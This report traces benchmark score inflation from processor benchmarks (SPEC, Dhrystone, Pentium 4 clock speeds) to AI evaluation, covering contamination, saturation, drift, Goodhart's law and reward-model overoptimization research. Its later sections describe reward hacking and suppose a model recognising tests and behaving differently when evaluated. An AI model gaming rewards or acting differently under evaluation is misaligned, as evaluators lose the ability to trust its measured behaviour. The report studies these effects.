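# When benchmark scores rise without matching gains in ability: processor benchmarks and AI evaluation

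## What a benchmark score stands for, and how it can stop doing so

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Engineers have compared processors this way since the 1970s, and AI developers now compare their models in much the same way, giving every system the same problems and publishing the results. Readers of those results rarely care about the particular problems. They take the score as evidence of how fast a computer will run their own programs, or how much real work an AI system can do. That evidence can become unreliable if developers tune a system to the test, if test questions end up in the text from which an AI model learns, or if the work itself changes while the test stays the same. The score can then keep rising even though it no longer tracks the performance readers care about.

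Over about four decades, people have documented cases in which processor benchmark scores rose without matching gains in performance, and similar cases are quickly accumulating in AI evaluation. Processors still became much faster over that period, and AI systems have become much more capable. It is hard to work out how much of a given rise in score reflects a real gain in speed or ability.

### Scores, targets and validity

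026.compress, a processor benchmark from the early 1990s, measures how long a computer takes to compress and decompress a one-megabyte file twenty times. Buyers don't need that particular task done, but the time gives them some indication of how fast the machine will compress data in general, and perhaps how fast it will run their other programs. A score's target is what the score is meant to stand for.

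An AI example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides it into three parts: the phenomenon of interest, which this report calls the target (multi-step mathematical reasoning); the task (short answers to word problems); and the metric (an exact match with the right answer).

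Validity is the degree to which differences in score reflect differences in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity*, the ability must exist, and variation in it must cause the variation in scores. The chapter gives the example of a coding benchmark with very stable rankings whose items came from a popular tutorial site. If the top models are exactly the ones trained on that site, the scores are repeatable but measure memorization. Repeating the test, or adding more items from the same site, would not expose the problem.

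A score is therefore valid only for a particular target. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more doubtful when readers treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

SPEC, the main publisher of processor benchmarks, recommends that buyers test machines with their own application and workload if they can. Often they cannot. It may be too hard to separate the relevant part of a program or to remove confidential information from the data, and few buyers can run their software on every machine on the market. So they use a stand-in, either a standard benchmark or a suite, which is several benchmarks that testers run and report together.

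### SPEC and the part the compiler plays

Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems, Sun and the trade paper *E. E. Times* founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, in October 1988 because buyers did not trust computer makers' claims about speed. Dixit opens *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* by remarking that such claims had a reputation "on par with the promises made by politicians during elections". Engineers were also frustrated. In SPEC's anniversary history, co-founder John Mashey recalls that they were "so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks". Most tests at the time were small programs, either fragments of larger ones or artificial mixtures of operations. SPEC's first suite, released in October 1989, had ten programs, most of them real applications such as a circuit simulator and a quantum chemistry code.

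AI evaluation has no equally settled set of practices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments on a draft guide in January 2026. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

SPEC distributes its programs as source code, the text that programmers write in languages such as C or Fortran. Software called a compiler must translate this text into simple numbered instructions that a processor can run, and different families of processors have different instruction sets. Any program has many correct translations, and some run far faster than others. A good compiler produces a fast one by keeping frequently used values in the processor's fastest storage, reordering instructions so that the chip spends less time idle, and removing work that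 doesn't affect the output.

SPEC illustrates the last of these with a benchmark that runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. A compiler is allowed to delete the whole loop, which makes the machine look a billion times faster than one whose compiler kept the loop, even if the two chips are identical. The remedy is to make every program print its answers and to check them.

Source code lets the same program run on chips with different instruction sets, but it has to be compiled, so a SPEC result measures the compiler as well as the chip and memory. SPEC intends this. Some critics in the early 1990s regarded speed gained through software as cheating. Dixit disagreed, arguing that users experience the whole system and that many compiler improvements vendors made for SPEC's programs also sped up other programs. That defence does not cover a compiler improvement that speeds up only the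 benchmark, which raises the score without improving the performance it stands for. SPEC later separated results with common compiler settings ("base") from results with settings chosen for each program ("peak").

### From run times to one number

SPEC's basic unit is the SPECratio, which is the time a reference machine took to run a program divided by the time the tested machine took. A higher ratio means a faster machine. In SPEC's example from the current suite, a program that plays Othello ran for 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and about 2,956 seconds on a newer system, for a ratio of 12.70.

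A suite yields one ratio per program, and SPEC combines the n ratios by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. Here is an invented suite of three programs.

| Program | Reference machine | Tested machine | SPECratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 s | 450 s | 2 |
| B | 1,200 s | 300 s | 4 |
| C | 3,000 s | 375 s | 8 |

The product of the ratios is 64, so the machine scores 4, the cube root of 64. The ordinary average would be about 4.7.

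SPEC can use any computer as its reference without changing how the tested machines compare with one another, because it combines each machine's ratios with a geometric mean. If machines X and Y run the same suite, X's score divided by Y's is the geometric mean of Y's time divided by X's time on each program, so the reference times cancel. With an ordinary average of the ratios, the choice of reference could change the comparison.

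Dixit gives other reasons for the choice, including that every program carries the same weight and that the result is "relatively immune" to variation on a single program. That immunity is only partial. Suppose an engineer finds a compiler trick that makes program C another eight times faster but leaves A and B unchanged. The ratios become 2, 4 and 64, and the score doubles from 4 to 8. The geometric mean dampens the jump, since an ordinary average would have risen fivefold, but a reader who sees only the total would still conclude that the machine is twice as fast. Speeding up one program out of n by a factor f multiplies the score by the nth root of f. With ten programs, the same trick would add about 23%, still enough to reorder close competitors. Something similar happened to SPEC's first suite with a program called matrix300.

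### How an AI evaluation is run

The simplest AI evaluations resemble a school exam. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator puts each question (an item) into a prompt, the text the model receives, which also includes instructions on how to answer. A grader then decides whether the model's reply counts as correct. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader is a few lines of code that look for the chosen letter, but in other evaluations it may be another AI model or a person. The score is the percentage of items answered correctly, usually averaged over several runs because a model's answers vary between runs.

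Evaluations of agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, need a more elaborate setup. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems reported in popular open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and tools for reading files or running commands, and tries to fix the problem. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. Software called a scaffold gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

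The scaffold plays roughly the same role in AI evaluation as the compiler does in processor benchmarking. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that switching the scaffold alone changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A published score therefore describes a model together with a scaffold, a prompt and a grader, so two scores under the same benchmark name may not be comparable.

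A SPECratio has no upper limit, since a machine can always be faster, but the share of items solved on an AI benchmark cannot exceed 100%.

### Inflation, saturation and drift

"Saturated", "gamed" and "outdated" describe different faults in a benchmark that need different evidence, though people often use the words interchangeably. Inflation is a rise in score larger than the rise in the target. Saturation means that scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate systems. Drift is a loss of validity because the target has changed while the test has not.

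The invented figures below show each fault over five years. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved by that year's best system. The rows below each score show what an evaluator would find if they could measure the work directly.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inflation:** score | 40 | 55 | 70 | 82 | 90 |
| New tasks of the same kind | 40 | 48 | 55 | 60 | 64 |
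| **Saturation:** score | 80 | 92 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Harder tasks of the same kind | 20 | 32 | 45 | 58 | 70 |
| **Drift:** score | 40 | 52 | 64 | 75 | 85 |
| Work as it was in year 1 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 75 | 85 |
| Work as it is now | 40 | 46 | 51 | 55 | 58 |

On a chart of inflation, the lines for score and ability start together and then diverge, with the score gaining 50 points and the ability 24. Under saturation, the score reaches its maximum and stays flat while the ability keeps rising. Under drift, the score still exactly tracks ability at the old work but no longer tracks ability at the current work.

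The public normally sees only the three score rows. Saturation is visible there, because the score stops rising once it has reached the maximum. Inflation and drift look like ordinary progress, because a score can keep rising through tuning, or while it accurately measures work that nobody needs any more. A new batch of questions written to the old specification would expose inflation, because the system would do worse on them, but not drift, because the system really is as good at the old work as its score indicates.

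Every ability row in the table goes up. A benchmark can lose much of its validity during years of real improvement, and proof that scores are inflated shows only that the improvement was smaller than it looked. Inflation also doesn't make a benchmark worthless. Bean and colleagues think contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over time, but they still call the benchmark generally valid.

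Saturation may even be good news. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a conversation between benchmark builders, Greg Burnham says a saturated benchmark is not a problem, because it has shown that models can now do its tasks. He says GPQA, from late 2023, took about two years to saturate.

Estimates of how common saturation is depend a good deal on the method used. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks with the measurement error they expected, and found high or very high saturation on 29. Their index detects whether the top models' scores are close together, which can also happen when scores are low, a condition they call stagnation. They also estimated error cautiously, treating a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. When they used the full number of items, the order of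 the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, so the count of 29 is a rough figure.

Processor benchmarks have no maximum score. The nearest equivalent is a program that finishes too quickly to time well, which Dixit gives as one reason SPEC replaced its first suite in 1992.

The same chapter gives a clear example of drift. Linpack, a test of linear algebra from 1976, works on a matrix of 100 by 100 numbers, which was large at the time. The matrix takes up about 80 kilobytes in double precision, and by the early 1990s it fitted into the cache, the small fast memory next to the processor, of many machines. Scientists with much bigger matrices had to wait for slower main memory, so a machine could score well on Linpack and still run their work slowly. In AI, drift is plainest in tests of factual knowledge. *When Benchmarks Age*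 (2025) examined well-known sets of factual questions that nobody had systematically updated as the facts changed, and found that their use was still growing. Citations of Natural Questions and TruthfulQA passed 1,000 in 2024 alone. A model with current knowledge loses the point on a question whose answer key is out of date, so drift can lower a score as well as raise it.

### Scores that are too low

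Errors in that direction are common in AI evaluation and usually come from faulty items, a bad grader or a clumsy setup. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results depended partly on chance and so could not be reproduced exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

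Such faults also distort trends. A chart that joined the two CORE-Bench results would show a 53-point gain for a model that had not changed. By the definition above, the entire gain is inflation, even though the later score is a much better measure of what the model could do.

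## Theory: why pressure on a score separates it from its target

Suppose a company spends a year raising its score on a suite of n tests. Some of the work improves the system at everything the suite is supposed to stand for. Call that the general gain, g. The rest helps only with particular tests, and s_i is the narrow gain on test i. The score on test i rises by g + s_i, so the average score rises by

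g + (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n)/n

while the target rises only by g. The mean narrow gain is the inflation. The same sum works for SPEC's geometric mean if the gains are logarithms of speedups, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

Whether a gain counts as general or narrow depends on the target. A compiler improvement that speeds up all matrix arithmetic is a general gain for a physicist whose programs do little else, but it is of little use to a bank.

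### Validity and the price of a point

Narrow gains inflate scores, but they don't always distort comparisons between companies. If every company gained 10 points from tuning, the year's progress would look 10 points too large, but the difference between any two companies' score gains would still equal the difference between their general gains. Validity falls when some companies gain more from tuning than others.

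Suppose general gains and mean narrow gains vary independently across companies and are both normally distributed. The fraction of the variation in score gains that comes from general gains is then the variance of general gains divided by the sum of the two variances. A reader can multiply a company's lead by this fraction to estimate how much of it comes from general gains, as in these invented cases.

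| Spread of general gains (standard deviation) | Spread of mean narrow gains | Share of variation that is general | Expected general lead of a company 20 points above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 80% | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 4 |

The independence assumption probably makes the score look more reliable than it is. Engineers who spend the year tuning for the benchmark have less time for general improvements, so large narrow gains may come with small general ones. One of the weaker systems can then get the highest score.

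How much a company tunes for a benchmark depends partly on how much work tuning takes compared with general improvement. Suppose a general improvement that raises every test in a suite by one point takes 50 engineer-weeks, while tuning that raises a single test by one point takes 2. Raising the average of a ten-test suite by one point through tuning then takes 20 engineer-weeks, so a company that cares only about the score will tune. With 40 tests, tuning would take 80 engineer-weeks, and general improvement would be less work. A larger suite therefore discourages tuning somewhat, unless one trick works on many of its tests. In practice, both kinds of gain take more work as engineers use up the easy ones, and the company will do some of each until the next point takes the same work either way. If general progress becomes harder while tuning stays easy, tuning will account for a larger share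 of the gains.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart made the best-known statement of the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). His law, quoted in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele adds that these regularities are genuine but depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data. Similarly, a benchmark might predict the speed of other programs very well when the machines' designers have never heard of it, but much less well once they start competing on it.

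People now usually quote a later version, which holds that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people make it a target. In this version, "target" means the number people try to raise rather than the thing it stands for. The wording is more absolute than Goodhart's "tend to", and his original was an observation with no theory behind it. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart described it to an interviewer as "a throwaway line in a speech".

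The psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more it tends to distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, which paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that when the score became the goal, the test became a worse measure of competence and the pupils' education suffered.

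### Four ways a score and its target come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the failures that Goodhart's law covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The processor and AI examples below are invented.

A buyer ranks 40 workstations by benchmark score and picks the top one. Its score reflects speed and some luck in how well the suite's programs suit its memory system, so the machine will probably be good, but less good than its score suggests. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it occurs because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. It can happen without cheating, and a developer who publishes the best of many submissions produces the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form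 to beat, because a careful reader can discount high scores, much as in the table above. The discount depends on how the errors are distributed. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme ability, score and ability can be negatively correlated among the top scorers, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between score and target no longer holds. For example, a benchmark might take two minutes to run. Among chips with ordinary power settings, speed over two minutes predicts speed over an afternoon. But an engineer trying to set a record could raise the power until the chip finishes the benchmark very quickly but overheats after ten minutes and slows down. Past results can't show how much to discount that chip's score, because they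 include no chips that ran so hot.

In the causal case, someone acts on a correlation and thereby breaks it. Suppose a developer trying to improve a model's mathematics notices that strong models set out their working neatly. Both the neatness and the skill come from long training on mathematical text. If the developer trains a weak model on layout alone, its score rises because the grader gives marks for clear working, but the model solves no more problems than before.

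Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. A computer maker knows that buyers rank machines by score, so it ships a compiler that looks for the benchmark's main loop and replaces it with hand-written instructions. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

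One compiler trick can involve several of these mechanisms at once. Distinguishing them still matters to an evaluator, because a statistical correction for luck will not remove the effect of a compiler built to recognise the test.

### Paying for the part that is measurable

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, formalise Campbell's worry about distorted work by modelling an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills and teach whatever the tests covered instead.

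In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, t_1, and an unmeasured one, t_2. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus rate, a, times the measured result. Apart from pay, the worker cares only about total effort, t_1 + t_2. With any bonus above zero, an extra hour pays more on the measured task than on the other, so the worker puts all the effort into the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and that a worker on a fixed wage is willing to divide that work as the employer asks.

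Suppose the job is worth t_1 × t_2 to the employer, where t_1 and t_2 are the hours spent on the measured and unmeasured tasks. On a fixed wage, the worker puts in 10 hours, split equally, so the job is worth 25. A bonus raises the total to 14 hours, but the worker spends them all on the measured task, so the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

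The answer changes if the tasks help each other. When the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate is

a = (B_1 − B_2·C_12/C_22) / (1 + rσ²(C_11 − C_12²/C_22)).

B_1 and B_2 are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C_11 and C_22 measure how quickly further effort on each task becomes harder for the worker, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The crucial term is C_12, which measures how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder. If it is positive, the tasks compete for the worker's effort and the employer should offer a smaller bonus, but if it is negative, effort on the measured task makes the other easier and a larger bonus is worthwhile.

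Benchmarks cause less distortion than in the fixed-wage example because general work also raises the score, so a company that wants a higher score still has a reason to improve its system for everyone. The sign of C_12 also has to be determined case by case. Dixit observed that many compiler improvements made for SPEC's programs sped up other software, which means the tasks helped each other. A trick that works on only one program takes time from general work without improving it.

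### An experiment that tracked both

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked both a score and its target. Developers often improve a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

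They optimized answers against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it writes answers the proxy scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the optimized ones, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms throughout. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence.

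The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Simple curves fitted the gold reward well, with constants α and β that differ between the methods. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, relative to the start | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
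| Value of d where the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 answers per question. The gain is 1 at the peak, and it falls to about 0.66 with 60,000 answers and to zero with about 24 million. Under the reinforcement learning curve, the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. That formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

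Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training comparisons generally helped. The researchers also tested two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Ordinary regressional error cannot fully explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not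 hold for models that could.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

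Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", which is stronger than the theorem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which a proxy overstates every reward by the same amount. The proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. The size of the errors matters less than whether optimization favours the answers that have them.

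Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root form fitted well, but for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

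In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of creative writing and used them to train other models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating from a separate gold judge. One model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a model whose judge had received no special training. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Either way, the judges' scores on a fixed test did not show how reliable they would be when another model was optimized against them.

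### Real gains under pressure

Systems can improve under pressure on a score even when Goodhart's law applies, and most of this evidence shows some improvement. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment rose before it fell, so stopping near the peak would have produced a better model than the original. Raychev and colleagues found substantial benefits from larger judges, even ones larger than the model being trained. Changes to the method can also move or remove the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, but kept improving when the selection rule subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar answers.

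Similarly, Manheim and Garrabrant argue that when teachers train pupils in test-taking, the scores become less informative but the pupils are not necessarily worse off. In the notation above, g and the mean narrow gain are both positive. The dispute in a particular case should be about their relative size, which cannot be determined from Goodhart's law or the score.

### Where AI models differ from processors

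A processor doesn't get better at a benchmark such as 026.compress by running it repeatedly. A lasting narrow gain requires someone to change the chip, the compiler or the settings, and that person generally knows why. The contractors in Texarkana likewise had to decide to teach the answers. But an AI model learns from text that may contain the test. This contamination can produce narrow gains without any effort, so even a developer with no wish to tune for the test may end up with an inflated score and not know how large the inflation is.

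Special compiler rules and AI training also differ in their side effects. A special rule in a compiler usually doesn't affect programs that don't trigger it, so at worst it brings no general gain. Training an AI model for one test changes numerical weights that the model uses for many kinds of task, so it can improve or damage performance on other tasks. This is how the gold reward could fall in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs.

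An AI model may also recognise a test. A compiler can do so only if a programmer has written a rule to look for certain code, and an inspector who finds the rule can read it. Test questions often look unlike ordinary requests, so a capable language model might infer that it is being evaluated and behave differently, without a built-in rule for either. This may matter little for a science question, since recognising the test doesn't supply the answer. It matters a great deal when evaluators want to know whether a model follows instructions or tells the truth when nobody is checking. In the processor cases, the adversary in adversarial Goodhart is always a person or a company, but in AI evaluation it could be the model itself.

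## The market record: clock speed, MIPS and other single numbers

Readers can learn a little about a number, without running any tests, from how companies advertise it. A company may keep quoting an old version of a test after a better one has come out, or drop a number it has promoted for years. Either choice is weak evidence, because the company may have several reasons for it. The best-documented processor cases concern clock speed and MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Buyers used both as scores, although neither is a benchmark, because neither requires a fixed set of tasks.

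### The execution-time equation

A processor's clock divides its work into very short steps called cycles. A 2 GHz chip goes through two billion cycles per second. To run a program, it executes some number of instructions, and each takes some number of cycles on average. Multiplying the two gives the total number of cycles, and dividing by the cycles per second gives the time:

execution time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock rate

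Cycles per instruction can be below one because a chip can work on several instructions at once. Here are three invented chips running the same program.

| Chip | Clock rate | Instructions | Cycles per instruction | Time | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 GHz | 3 billion | 1.5 | 2.25 s | 1,333 |
| B | 1.5 GHz | 3 billion | 1.0 | 2.00 s | 1,500 |
| C | 1.5 GHz | 5 billion | 0.75 | 2.50 s | 2,000 |

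Chip A's clock is a third faster than B's, but A takes 12.5% longer because it needs 50% more cycles for each instruction.

MIPS is the clock rate in megahertz divided by the average cycles per instruction, so it ranks chips A and B correctly. But it doesn't account for how many instructions the job takes. Chip C has a different instruction set with simpler instructions and needs more of them to do the same job, so it has the highest MIPS but finishes last.

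### MIPS and Dhrystone

*The Trouble with Benchmarks* (Slater, 1992), an editorial in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, describes how the industry tried to fix this. Vendors moved from native MIPS, an actual count of instructions, to "VAX MIPS", in which a rating of 10 meant ten times the speed of a VAX 11/780 minicomputer. Ratings once again compared running times, but vendors still had to choose which program to time. Most used Dhrystone, a small artificial program that Reinhold Weicker of Siemens had published in 1984.

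Optimizing compilers soon began to delete parts of Dhrystone as unused code. In *Dhrystone Benchmark*, Weicker (1988) explains that they were deleting too many statements, so version 2 prints its main variables at the end. It also rearranges some arithmetic in which a division cancelled out a multiplication, which a compiler could have detected. *IMD4 Synthetic Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, estimates that compilers could easily discard 25% of the Dhrystone code. If that code accounted for a quarter of the running time, removing it would raise the score by a third.

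Version 2 still left room for tuning. On a VAX 11/785, Weicker found that the C version spent 23% of its time copying and comparing strings of text, and the chip maker MIPS reported 34% for its R3000 processor. At 34%, doubling the speed of the two library functions that do this work would raise the score by about 20%. Weicker thought this fair, since real programs also handle a lot of text, but admitted that Dhrystone's comparisons ran longer than most. The chip designer ARM later found that switching compilers alone could change Dhrystone results by as much as 100%.

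In May 1992, four years after version 2 of Dhrystone appeared, many companies still quoted version 1.1. Slater said they did so because it gave bigger numbers. A vendor might have wanted to allow comparison with older published results, but that would justify quoting both versions. Vendors similarly kept quoting SPEC's 1989 figures after the 1992 suite replaced them. These choices are good evidence that the old versions were easier to score well on and that marketing departments knew it, but they don't show how much any one company's figure was inflated.

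Native MIPS also became popular again. Sun's SuperSPARC could start three instructions per cycle at 40 MHz, for a peak of 120 MIPS. Real programs can't sustain that rate because some instructions have to wait for the results of others.

### The Pentium 4

Intel introduced the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at clock rates of up to 1.5 GHz, when its Pentium III ran at about 1 GHz. Much of the increase came from a longer pipeline, the series of stages that each do part of the work on an instruction before passing it on. With more stages, each has less to do, so the clock can run faster.

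A longer pipeline wastes more time when the chip predicts a branch wrongly. Programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on a result the chip doesn't have yet, so it predicts the result and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it has to discard the work and start again down the other path. *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, by Hinton, Sager and colleagues at Intel, gives the length of the misprediction pipeline as 20 stages, against 10 in the Pentium III. If one instruction in a hundred is a wrongly predicted branch, and each wastes a full pipeline of cycles, the longer pipeline adds 0.2 cycles per instruction instead of 0.1. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that a 50% increase in frequency might raise performance by only 30%.

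They also compared a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 with a 1 GHz Pentium III. Dividing each result by 1.5 gives the speed per clock cycle.

| Work | Pentium 4 speed (Pentium III = 1) | Speed per cycle (Pentium III = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC floating-point suite | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Video encoding | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| 3D games | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| Video editing | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| MP3 encoding | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| SPEC integer suite | 1.20 | 0.80 |
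| Winstone 2000 content creation | 1.13 | 0.75 |

The result for SPEC's integer programs matches Chu's estimate in *AMD Is Playing a Risky Numbers Game* (2001) that the Pentium 4 did 20% less per cycle than its predecessor. A buyer who judged the chip by clock rate saw a 50% gain, but the real gain was 13% for someone who ran software like that in the Winstone test, so most of the rise was inflation. For a scientist running floating-point programs, the clock rate understated the gain, partly because the chip had a faster connection to memory and new instructions that handled several numbers at once.

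According to Hinton and colleagues, Intel's 286, 386, 486 and first Pentium had pipelines of similar depth and would have run at similar clock rates if made with the same manufacturing process. Over those generations, a higher clock rate mostly meant better manufacturing, which sped up nearly everything. The next design allowed a higher clock rate by roughly doubling the number of pipeline stages, and the Pentium 4 doubled the number again.

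It is less clear whether Intel lengthened the pipeline in order to advertise a higher clock speed. Salon's *Geeks declare war on Intel* (2001) reported that critics thought marketing had shaped the design and that an Intel spokesman denied it. The published trade-off made sense if the clock rate rose enough, so the design alone can't show Intel's motive.

### Apple's demonstration and AMD's model numbers

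Apple had a strong interest in discrediting clock speed, because its Macintosh computers used PowerPC chips with much lower clock rates than Intel's. At a New York trade show in July 2001, Steve Jobs showed an 867 MHz PowerPC G4 finishing a task in 45 seconds that took 82 seconds on a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. Jobs called the belief that clock speed measures performance "the megahertz myth". Multiplying each time by the clock rate gives about 39 billion cycles for the G4 and 139 billion for the Pentium 4, more than three and a half times as many. The Pentium 4 must have executed more instructions, needed more cycles per instruction, or both.

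One such example is enough to prove that a chip with a lower clock rate can be faster. It is poor evidence that the G4 was faster in general, because Apple chose the task. Low End Mac, which covered the event, reported that the G4 rendered a Photoshop project 84% faster and a video more than twice as fast. In its press release, Apple (2001) claimed a similar advantage for a more expensive machine with two 800 MHz processors, and noted in a footnote that the figure came from "commonly used operations" in Photoshop.

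*Megahertz Myth* (2002), a post on the blog USS Clueless, complained that Apple had never published the image, the filters or the PC's configuration for a similar demonstration earlier in 2001, so nobody could repeat it. The blog was openly hostile to Apple, but the complaint was reasonable. The post also cited an independent graphics test from 2002, in which a Mac with two 1 GHz G4s lost every comparison to a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 and to a PC with two 1.67 GHz Athlons. The two PCs finished close together despite their very different clock rates, which is better evidence against clock speed as a measure of performance than Apple's demonstration.

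AMD, Intel's main competitor, tried to replace clock speed with a better number. In October 2001 it launched the Athlon XP with model numbers, selling a 1.53 GHz chip as the "1800+". Dataquest's *Speed No More* explains that AMD ran standard benchmarks on the new chips and on the older Athlon, then named each new chip after the clock speed the older design would need to match it. Most people took the number as the clock speed of an equivalent Pentium 4, although AMD denied this, as Internet News reported in *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon*.

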